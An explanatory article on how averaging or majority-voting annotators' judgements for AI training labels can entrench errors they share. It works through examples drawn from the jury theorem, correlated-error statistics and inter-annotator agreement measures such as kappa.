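# Why averaging many annotators can entrench the errors they share

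## How are human judgements turned into labels, and what is a shared blind spot?

AI developers rely on people, called annotators or raters, to judge which data and outputs are correct, harmful or good. An annotator looks at an item, such as a photograph, a social-media post or a chatbot's answer, and records a judgement. Because individuals make mistakes, developers often ask several annotators about the same item and then average their judgements or take the majority view. The result is a label, which developers use to train models and to test finished ones. Combining judgements in this way, called aggregation, works well against mistakes that differ from person to person. It does not remove a mistake that most of the annotators share, and it makes that mistake look like a consensus.

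Suppose a user asks a chatbot which planet is closest to Earth on average over time. One answer is just "Mercury." The other is three confident paragraphs about Venus, which is nearly Earth's size and comes within about 40 million kilometres of us, and it concludes that Venus is the closest. The short answer is right. Venus comes nearer than any other planet, but it also spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, and Mercury's average distance is smaller. Five annotators compare the two answers. Four of them vaguely remember that Venus is the nearest planet, see a long and detailed answer, and pick it without looking anything up. The fifth checks and picks the short one, but the majority vote labels the wrong answer as the better one.

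A shared blind spot is a kind of item on which most annotators err in the same direction, for the same reason. One bad label among thousands does little harm, but the four annotators who fell for the Venus essay will probably fall for other wrong answers that are long, fluent and tedious to check. Their errors then form a pattern that a model can learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

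### From judgements to labels

Annotators' judgements can be recorded as quality labels, which give one item a score or a category, such as 4 out of 5 or "toxic", or as preference labels, which record which of two or more answers an annotator judged better. Developers usually use preference labels to train chatbots, mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The annotator typically sees two answers side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales allow ties and others force a choice, and developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The preferred answer may still be incorrect because, as Lambert notes, it only has to beat the alternatives shown, and sometimes all the answers are wrong.

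Single judgements are noisy, so several people rate each item. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing for language models, takes its guidance from an older collection in which 50 people rated 11,075 drawings. Two people's creativity scores for the same drawing correlated at only .39. The median number of ratings per drawing was eight, and the average of eight ratings had a reliability of .84, meaning that it should correlate at about .84 with the average from eight other raters in the same pool.

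The simplest aggregation rule is the majority vote. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each comparison, at one cent apiece, and the majority decided. At that price, workers have little reason to look up facts they don't know.

Other projects average the judgements. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) used annotators' ratings of whether a language model should answer a question directly or first fetch fresh information with a tool, on a scale from 0 (surely answer directly) to 3 (surely use the tool). Items with a mean between 0.5 and 2.5 were discarded as too uncertain, which left 3,016 of 5,592. On a similar scale for the Mercury item, from 0 (surely the short answer) to 3 (surely the long one), four 3s and one 0 would average 2.4, so the same rule would discard it.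 If the fifth annotator had also skipped the check, the mean would have been 3, and the wrong label would have stayed in the data as a confident one.

Large preference collections combine several such steps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a set of 40,476 comparisons with more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team dropped any pair for which someone marked both answers as invalid. For the rest, it kept the three scores that agreed most closely, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. If the Mercury item, with the short answer first, received scores of +2, +2, +2, +1 and −3, this process would keep the three +2s and label the long answer as better.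 It would discard the −3 from the only annotator who checked. NVIDIA's annotators were better placed than this imaginary panel, since the guidelines encouraged them to search the web and the specialist subsets required relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. But the filter would still treat a careful dissenter's score the same way as a careless one's.

Instead of taking a vote on each item, developers can pool all the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads an answer and returns a score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that one beats the other. If long answers win four comparisons out of five against short ones, the odds are 4 to 1 and the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4 points in favour of the long answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes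 the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the annotators were using, so if they judged by length, the score includes length. Developers can also train reward models on quality scores, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the Bradley-Terry approach with regression models that learn to predict annotators' ratings directly.

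In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labels influence a chatbot's behaviour through a reward model. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to users' questions, collect preference labels on its answers, and train the reward model on those labels. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People never judge most of these new answers, so an error that annotators share on a few thousand comparisons can affect the chatbot's behaviour on any number of prompts they never saw.

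### Repeatable and right

Measurement theory, which psychologists and survey researchers developed for tests and questionnaires, distinguishes reliability, which is how repeatable a measurement is, from validity, which is whether it measures what it should. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that annotation teams routinely treat evidence of reliability as evidence of validity, because agreement between annotators is easy to compute and the truth often isn't available. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They write that annotators can agree with one another while misreading a concept, applying the same flawed assumption or following an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The Mercury label is an example. A fresh panel from the same pool would probably choose Venus again, so the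 label is fairly reliable but still wrong. Similarly, the .84 for the drawings shows that another eight raters would rank them much as the first eight did, but not whether any of them were rating creativity.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make the distinction more precise by splitting the error in a judgement into three parts that add together. The first comes from the annotator, as when someone without medical knowledge consistently marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. The second varies from moment to moment, as when a tired annotator misjudges a claim they got right earlier. The third comes from the item being ambiguous or hard. In their equation, this item error has no annotator index, which means it is the same for everyone who judges the item, so recruiting more people from the same pool does not shrink it. A shared blind spot is an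 item error that is in the same direction across a whole class of items.

An observer who sees only the judgements therefore has two explanations for agreement: the label may be correct, or the annotators may share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for mixed teams of people and AI models, updates the probability of each as judgements come in.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Descriptions of datasets often stress that the annotators were independent, which usually means that they didn't see each other's answers. Statisticians use the word more strictly, to mean that one annotator's error on an item gives no information about whether another annotator errs on it. Annotators who never confer can still make strongly correlated errors.

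*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains that opinions can be correlated because one person influences another or because something else influences both. For example, sunny weather might incline every juror to see the good in a defendant. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit then raises the probability that the weather is sunny, and so the probability that the next juror will acquit, although the two have never spoken. Similarly, if one annotator gets an item wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too, because the item is probably misleading.

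Annotators share many influences on their judgement. They read the same instructions on the same interface, often under time pressure, and the same company may have trained them. Wang and colleagues noticed that one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts ("better"), while a second vendor's clustered around "about equal". They suspect that the first vendor had trained its annotators, openly or tacitly, to judge more strongly, but acknowledge that the second vendor's prompts may simply have been easier. Culture can also influence judgements. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Other influences are habits of mind that nobody thinks to mention in the guidelines, among which Lambert includes the preference for flattering,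 agreeable answers.

Keeping annotators apart is still worthwhile because it stops a persuasive colleague from swaying the panel, but it doesn't remove any of these other causes.

### What "error" means

The Mercury item, as posed so far, has a right answer, but many items do not. Whether a majority can be wrong depends on what the label is meant to record. Asking the annotators a different question about the same pair of answers shows the difference.

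When developers ask annotators "Which answer is correct?", a fact determines the correct label, and a label that doesn't match it is wrong however many annotators choose it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, says that such annotators serve as evidence, so developers should choose them for what they know and have reason to change their own minds when knowledgeable annotators disagree with them.

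A written definition settles some questions, such as "Which answer follows our style guide?" Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give the example of a rubric for how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Adding the day and "reading all the materials" raises it to 1, and naming the five assigned articles raises it to 2. The last goal is a 2 only because the rubric defines it that way, so an error here is a departure from the definition as its writers meant it. Coyne calls the annotators' role in such cases "extension", because they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences".

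An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much the definition has to spell out. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
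|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not improve agreement, because people fell back on their own views. Detailed guidelines brought them close to agreement. Even then, annotators can share a blind spot if they all misread the same clause. The definition itself can also be wrong. If a style guide told annotators to prefer the more detailed answer, they would be labelling correctly when they picked the Venus essay, and the mistake would be that of whoever wrote the guide.

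Finally, when the question is "Which answer do you like better?", the label records a taste, and neither the four annotators who enjoyed the Venus essay nor the fifth has made a mistake. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no fact to look up. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among chatbot answers that expressed different values, and found wide differences within every country. They give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If 70 per cent preferred the secular reply, that would be a fact about the population, not a blind spot. Coyne adds that high agreement is not even desirable here,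 because the annotators represent a public that disagrees.

Even in matters of taste, an annotator's recorded answer can be wrong, because it can differ from what the person actually likes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such gaps are common, since people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that averaging works where the concept is clear, opinions are stable and the question captures them, because disagreement is then mostly random error.

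Real instructions often blur the three situations. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that such wording does not specify whose standard to apply. A click on the Venus essay may mean "this is true", "this is what the company wants" or "I enjoyed this".

Asking annotators for their reasons helps to separate errors from legitimate variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label and then, in a second round, judge whether the labels and explanations held up. A label counts as an error if the reason behind it is invalid, and as legitimate variation if the reason is valid. "I like a full explanation" would pass as a reason for choosing the Venus essay. "Venus is the closest on average" should fail, but a panel whose members all share the misconception would accept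 it.

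## What error does averaging remove, and what does it leave?

Suppose annotators score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, and the score it deserves is 4. The answer is long and fluent, so people tend to give it about 6. Individuals scatter around that figure, because some are generous, some are strict and some are tired. Each score is then the sum of three parts:

score = deserved score + b + e

Here b is the bias all the annotators share, in this case +2, and e is the individual's own error. Across the pool, e averages zero and has variance σ². We assume σ² is 9, so a typical deviation is 3 points.

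Averaging n scores leaves b as it was, since every score contains it. The individual errors partly cancel, and if they are statistically independent, the variance of their mean is σ²/n. The error of the average score is therefore b plus the mean of the e's. Squaring that sum produces b², the square of the mean individual error, and a cross term, which is zero on average because the e's are. This gives the formula

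expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²/n

| Annotators | Shared part, b² | Individual part, σ²/n | Total | Share due to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 31% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 69% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.45 | 4.45 | 90% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.09 | 4.09 | 98% |

Going from one annotator to five cuts the squared error by more than half, to 5.8. Adding another 95 annotators lowers it to 4.09, but adding more can never lower it below 4, which corresponds to an error of 2 points.

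The average looks more precise as annotators are added, because its standard error, 3/√n, reflects only the individual scatter. If five annotators average 6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 8.6, which includes the deserved score of 4. With a hundred annotators and the same average, the interval narrows to about 5.4 to 6.6 and excludes 4. The narrow interval measures only reliability, but a developer could easily read it as evidence that the answer deserves a 6.

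### When a majority finds the truth

A majority vote can amplify a shared error. The classic result in favour of voting, the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, helps explain why. It assumes that an odd number of voters each choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is above one half, and the votes are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

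The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many votes, the share of correct ones settles near p, the probability that each vote is correct. Because p is more than half, the majority is then almost certain to be correct. If annotators err independently and each is right 80% of the time on every item, a majority vote among five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right 98.8% of the time. The reverse holds when p is below half. If p is 0.4, the share of correct votes settles near 40%, so the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

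Condorcet's assumption that the annotators are equally good matters less than some of his others. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews proofs that the theorem still holds for large groups if the average competence stays above one half by a fixed amount, and that an unequal panel does at least as well as an equal one with the same average. Three people who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the average is the same and the majority is always right.

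Differences between items are much more troublesome. An annotator who is right 80% of the time over a whole dataset may be right 90% of the time on most items and 40% of the time on the rest. On the rest, the theorem works in reverse, and adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A new panel may also find the same items hard. *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment*, a 2012 study of how people answer quiz questions, put the same 120 questions to two groups and compared the percentage of correct answers to each question. The percentages correlated at about 0.90 between the groups in one experiment and 0.82 in another.

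### Why 101 votes can be worse than five

In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of the items are easy and 20% are misleading. Each annotator is right with probability 0.9 on an easy item and 0.4 on a misleading one, and the annotators' errors on any given item are independent. One annotator is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the items.

A majority of five is right if three, four or five of its members are. On an easy item, those probabilities are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, which add up to 0.991. On a misleading item they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, or 0.317 in total. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.991 + 0.2 × 0.317, or 85.7%. The same calculation for other panels gives these results:

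| Votes per item | Easy items right | Misleading items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 24.7% | 84.9% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 17.4% | 83.5% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% | 80.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A panel of 101 annotators is hardly more accurate than a single annotator, but it makes different mistakes. Out of every 100 labels, the single annotator gets about 20 wrong, 8 on easy items and 12 on misleading ones. The panel also gets about 20 wrong, practically all on misleading items. A model trained on the single annotator's labels would be given the correct answer for 40% of the misleading items, compared with 2% for a model trained on the panel's labels.

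Repeating the labeling would not expose the problem either. Two single annotators who label the same misleading item are both wrong 36% of the time, while two panels of 101 are both wrong about 96% of the time. When most annotators are inclined to make the same mistake, averaging entrenches it, because a majority vote turns a frequent mistake into a nearly certain one and a second panel will almost always agree with the first.

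Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out exactly why accuracy can rise and then fall. Two additional votes can change the outcome only when the existing panel is split by a single vote. If q is the probability that an annotator is right on an item, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the majority's accuracy on that item by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

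where C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to pick n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. The factor 2q − 1 is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, so it determines whether more votes help or hurt. The factor in square brackets determines how long the effect lasts. It is 0.09 for the easy items and 0.24 for the misleading ones, so the gains on easy items run out quickly while the losses on misleading items continue. Going from three votes to five adds 1.6 percentage points to overall accuracy through the easy items and takes away 0.7 through the misleading ones. Going from five to seven adds 0.47 and takes away 0.55, and from then on every extra pair of votes does harm.

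With more misleading items, a large panel can be worse than a single annotator. In one of Liu's examples, q, the chance that an annotator is right, is 0.9 on 70% of the items and 0.4 on the other 30%. Accuracy starts at 75% with one vote, peaks at 78.9% with five, drops below its starting point at 23, and approaches 70% as more votes are added. In general, the limit is the share of items on which an annotator is more likely right than wrong, plus half of any items on which the chances are even. Liu cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues that found a curve of this shape in practice. GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice physics questions repeatedly, and the accuracy of its majority answer rose and then fell as the number of calls grew.

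The best panel size depends on the mix of items, and a trial with only a few votes per item can't always reveal it. Liu proves that if a developer collects five votes per item and knows the right answers, the data, however many items they cover, determine the accuracy of panels of up to five, but in general not of larger ones. For example, a majority of five is right 51.9% of the time if every annotator is right 51% of the time on every item, and 48.1% of the time if every annotator is right 49% of the time. As more votes are added, the first majority's accuracy approaches 100% and the second's approaches zero. Liu also shows that adding a fourth annotator to a panel of three doesn't change accuracy on average if a coin toss settles ties.

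### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

A simple common influence can produce the figures of 0.9 and 0.4. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) studies voters who each follow a shared source with probability π and otherwise rely on their own judgement. In the simplest case, the source and the voters' own judgements are equally accurate. For example, annotators might follow the same top search result half the time and otherwise think for themselves, with the search result and their own thinking each right 80% of the time. An annotator is then right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the search result is right, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when it is wrong. The search result is right for 80% of the items, so this is the same dataset as before.

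The shared search result makes the annotators' errors correlated. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if one annotator's mistakes carry no information about another's and 1 if everyone is wrong on exactly the same items. For this kind of influence, Karge shows that ρ equals π², which is 0.25 here.

From ρ one can calculate how many annotators with uncorrelated errors would be as informative as the actual panel. If each annotator is right with overall probability p and the errors are uncorrelated, the share of correct votes in a panel of n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of annotators has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A panel of uncorrelated annotators would have the same variance if its size were

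effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.25, the ceiling is 4, and five annotators are worth 2.5 uncorrelated ones, eleven are worth 3.1 and 101 are worth 3.9. Even a weak correlation has a large effect. Aksu calculates in *Odds Law* (2026) that at ρ = 0.1 a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that supply numerical estimates, mainly those whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can fall rapidly. Similarly, if the individual errors have a correlation of ρ, the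 term σ²/n in the formula for scores at the start of this section becomes σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which never falls below ρσ². A shared error counts as bias if it is the same on every item, and shows up as correlation if it is too high on some items and too low on others.

For votes, however, the effective number measures only how closely the share of correct votes clusters around its average. It does not determine how often the majority is right. Three annotators with uncorrelated errors who are each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority 89.6% of the time. The search-result panel never gets above 85.7%, even when its effective number is nearly 4.

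Aksu proves that, as a panel grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the common cause pushes individual accuracy below one half. (The proof excludes the case in which accuracy is exactly one half.) For any given state of the common cause, the remaining errors are independent, so the share of correct votes in a growing panel approaches the individual accuracy for that state. If that accuracy is below one half, the majority of a large enough panel will almost certainly be wrong. In the example, the search result is wrong for 20% of items and lowers accuracy to 0.4 on those items, so the majority's error rate approaches 20% rather than zero.

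The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between two assumptions of the jury theorem, independence and competence. Votes become independent only after we account for everything that influences them jointly, such as the evidence, the instructions and the setting. But the more of these circumstances we specify, the more likely it is that some combinations are misleading, and people are usually wrong in those cases. The two assumptions therefore rarely both hold for a real panel.

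### Why correlation alone does not make a majority wrong

If the annotators relied on the search result less often, a large panel would recover. Suppose they follow it 30% of the time. Each annotator is then right with probability 0.86 when the search result is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. Their errors are still correlated, with ρ at 0.09, but most annotators now get even the misled items right. A majority vote of 101 annotators would be right on about 89% of those items, and a large enough panel would be right on nearly all of them. The threshold is 37.5%, where each annotator's accuracy on the misled items is 0.8 × 0.625, or exactly one half. Karge's more general condition gives the same threshold. Below it, correlation only increases the number of annotators a developer needs, whereas above it, adding annotators lowers the majority's accuracy on the misled items.

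Two datasets can have the same average accuracy and the same error correlation but very different majority-vote accuracy when there are many annotators. In the 80/20 dataset, average accuracy is 80% and ρ is 0.25. Both values are the same in a dataset where every annotator is certain to be right on half of the items and has a 0.6 chance of being right on each of the others. In this second dataset, a majority of five is right on 84.1% of the items, slightly less than in the 80/20 dataset, but a majority of 101 is right on 99%, and accuracy approaches 100% as more annotators are added.

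Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review work by Kaniovski showing that individual competence and pairwise correlation together do not determine the majority's accuracy. However, a result by Ladha, which Arrhenius and Markström restate, gives a lower bound using only the average competence and the pairwise correlations. For a very large panel with an average competence of 80% and a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.25, the majority is correct at least 69% of the time. The majority is correct 80% of the time in one of the two datasets and 100% in the other, so the bound holds for both but does not distinguish between them.

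A high ρ is therefore a good reason to doubt that extra annotators will add much. To find out whether and where the majority is wrong, a developer has to know how accuracy varies between kinds of items, which requires correct answers for at least some items.

### What averaging does well

None of this makes a single annotator a better choice in general. Adding four annotators removed 7.2 of the 13 points of squared error in the first table and cut the share of wrong labels from 20% to 14.3% in the 80/20 dataset. Individual error is often large, as it was with the drawings in the previous section.

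Averaging can also remove biases, provided that different annotators have different ones. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan and the Santa Fe Institute, expresses this in what he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The crowd's squared error is the squared distance between the average score and the true score, and diversity is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their average. Suppose the true score is 4 and four annotators give 2, 3, 6 and 7, so that two are too strict and two too lenient. Their average squared error is 4.5 and their diversity is 4.25. Subtracting the second from the first gives the crowd's squared error, 0.25. If they had given 5, 6, 6 and 7, their average squared error would still have been 4.5, but all four would have been too lenient. Diversity would have been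 0.5, and the crowd's squared error would have been 4.

The best-known example comes from a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, where about 800 people tried to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton analysed their guesses. In Page's version of the calculation, the average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the mean was off by less than one. The median guess, 1,207 pounds, was also within 1% of the true weight of 1,198 pounds, according to Boston University's *The wisdom of the crowd and prediction markets*.

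Page's equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers. Since diversity can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its contributors. But adding people with unusual opinions doesn't necessarily improve a label, because a new annotator who is far from the truth raises the average individual error as well as the diversity. The guarantee also doesn't extend to every weighted average. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) derives the condition under which a weighted average beats an individual picked at random, which depends on the bias of the weighted average and on how the judges' errors vary together. An average that puts most of its weight on one badly biased person can fail to meet this condition.

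Majority voting works best when annotators make their mistakes on different items. If three annotators are each right on two thirds of the items, and exactly one of them is wrong on each item, their majority is always right. Their errors are negatively correlated, and Arrhenius and Markström point out that the guarantee for the majority improves as the correlations become more negative. Real annotators who read the same instructions and use the same search engine are unlikely to come close to this, but the example shows why adding a different kind of annotator can be more useful than adding another of the same kind.

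Errors can also cancel when there are more than two possible answers. Liu considers items with three options on which annotators are right less than half the time. If they choose the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a large panel will choose the wrong one. If the 60% splits evenly between two wrong answers, the correct answer has the most support and a large panel will find it. Errors cannot cancel this way when annotators must pick the better of two chatbot answers, because everyone who is wrong picks the same one.

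Larger panels can be at least as accurate overall even when some items are misleading. Liu shows that adding votes never lowers overall accuracy if, for every item on which annotators are right 40% of the time, there is at least one on which they are right 60% of the time, and likewise at every other distance from 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption a "tendency to competence" and considers it more plausible than Condorcet's. The 80/20 dataset violates it because it has no items at 60% to offset those at 40%. Even when the assumption holds, adding votes makes the majority less accurate on items below 50%, but overall accuracy doesn't show this because the majority improves on other items.

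Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, quotes a review by Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, who concluded that groups often outperform individuals but typically fall short of their most able members. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more annotators or for more time from each one. In a simple model by Arrhenius and Markström, a person starts with a 50% chance of being right, and the chance rises steadily with the time spent on the question. If one annotator has enough time to reach 80%, three who split that time equally reach 60% each, and their majority is right only 64.8% of the time. This result depends on competence growing steadily and on the three learning nothing from each other. It is consistent with the Mercury and Venus example, in which one person who looked up the answer was more useful than four who didn't.

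### A crowd that kept backing favourites

The models show what happens if most people lean the same way, but not whether people would keep doing so with money at stake and regular feedback. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) tested this on American football fans over a whole season in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*. The fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games against a point spread, the number of points by which the favourite is expected to win. A bet on the favourite succeeds only if that team wins by more than the spread, so an accurate spread makes the two sides of the bet about equally good. The researchers increased the spreads, which usually made the underdog the better bet.

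A wise crowd would have moved towards the underdogs, but these fans predicted favourites 89% of the time, according to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). When the researchers warned bettors that the spreads had gone up, the figure fell only to 83%. The bias grew over the season, even as the fans gained experience. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their successes and failures in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

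The researchers chose the spreads so that intuition would mislead people, so the experiment can't show how common such questions are. It does show that knowledge, money and feedback may not be enough to remove a shared error. Adding more fans of the same kind would have made the majority's preference for favourites more certain. The crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate when it estimated how many points would separate the two teams instead of choosing a side of the bet.

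## Does high agreement between annotators show that the labels are right?

High agreement between annotators rules out some faults, such as widespread random clicking, but not errors that the annotators share. Developers can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) notes that reporting it is common practice in language research, and readers easily take a high figure as a sign that the labels are correct.

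### What the coefficients correct for

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why this figure can mislead. Chance agreement depends on the number of categories, so people who choose at random agree half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is also high when one category dominates. If two annotators each label a random 95% of utterances as statements and the rest as requests, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the utterances by chance.

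Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each labelled at random but used every category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong. Other coefficients extend this measure to more than two annotators and to numerical scores.

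| Measure | Used for | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two annotators, categories | Nothing |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, categories | Chance, based on each annotator's own use of the categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | Larger panels, categories | Chance, based on the whole panel's use of the categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any panel, categories or scales | Chance, with near misses on a scale counting less than wide ones |
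| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Differences between raters and random scatter, which it separates from differences between items |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between items. In the version used below, it is lower when some raters are stricter than others.

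### How a kappa of 0.8 can hide 20 errors

Suppose two annotators sort 100 items into A and B. They agree on 45 A's and 45 B's and differ on the other 10, where each of them chooses A five times. Observed agreement is 0.9. Each annotator uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If all 90 agreed labels are correct, the two annotators are right 95% of the time on average, since one of them is right on each disputed item. If both are wrong on 20 of the agreed items, their average accuracy falls to 75%, but kappa is still 0.8 because its formula uses only the labels they gave. It would still be 0.8 if all 90 agreed labels were wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses, who may share a prejudice and so give the same wrong account of an event.

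A shared error can even raise kappa. Suppose the 90 agreed labels are correct, and then a cue leads both annotators to the wrong answer on the 10 disputed items. They now agree on everything, so kappa rises from 0.8 to 1, while their average accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

If two annotators are each right with probability q on an item with two options, and their errors on that item are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the previous section's example, they agree 82% of the time on the easy items, where q was 0.9, and 52% of the time on the misleading items, where q was 0.4. If q on the misleading items fell to 0.1, agreement on them would rise to 82%.

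### When everyone sees the same suggestion

Labels suggested by a language model are a shared cue, because every annotator sees them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five crowdworkers label each quote taken from community conversations about health and vaccination. Without suggestions, all five annotators applied only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When the interface highlighted the proposed labels in advance, the figure rose to 38%. The share applied by at least three annotators rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

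The task was subjective, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra agreement was on wrong labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) did compare the quality of labels. Trained students at MIT labelled the grammar of 360 sentences. For one version, a student labelled each sentence from scratch and another student corrected the labels. For two others, students corrected the output of a computer program. Where the versions differed, a further student judged the labels without knowing their source. The judges preferred the labels made from scratch in 57% to 64% of these cases, depending on the program and the type of label.

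Good label suggestions can improve accuracy, however. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggestions agreed more with one another and were also more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are good. The increase therefore indicates better labels only if the suggestions are better than the annotators' own judgement. Experts are affected too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

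### Why 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.23

A low coefficient doesn't prove that the labels are bad either. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether language models can find wording in the news that triggers cognitive biases. Two of its annotators looked for appeals to the "bandwagon effect" in 50 articles. They agreed on 45 articles, or 90%, the same rate as in the example above, but their kappa was 0.23. One had marked the effect in three articles and the other in four, so they would have agreed on 87% of articles by chance, nearly always by both marking the effect as absent.

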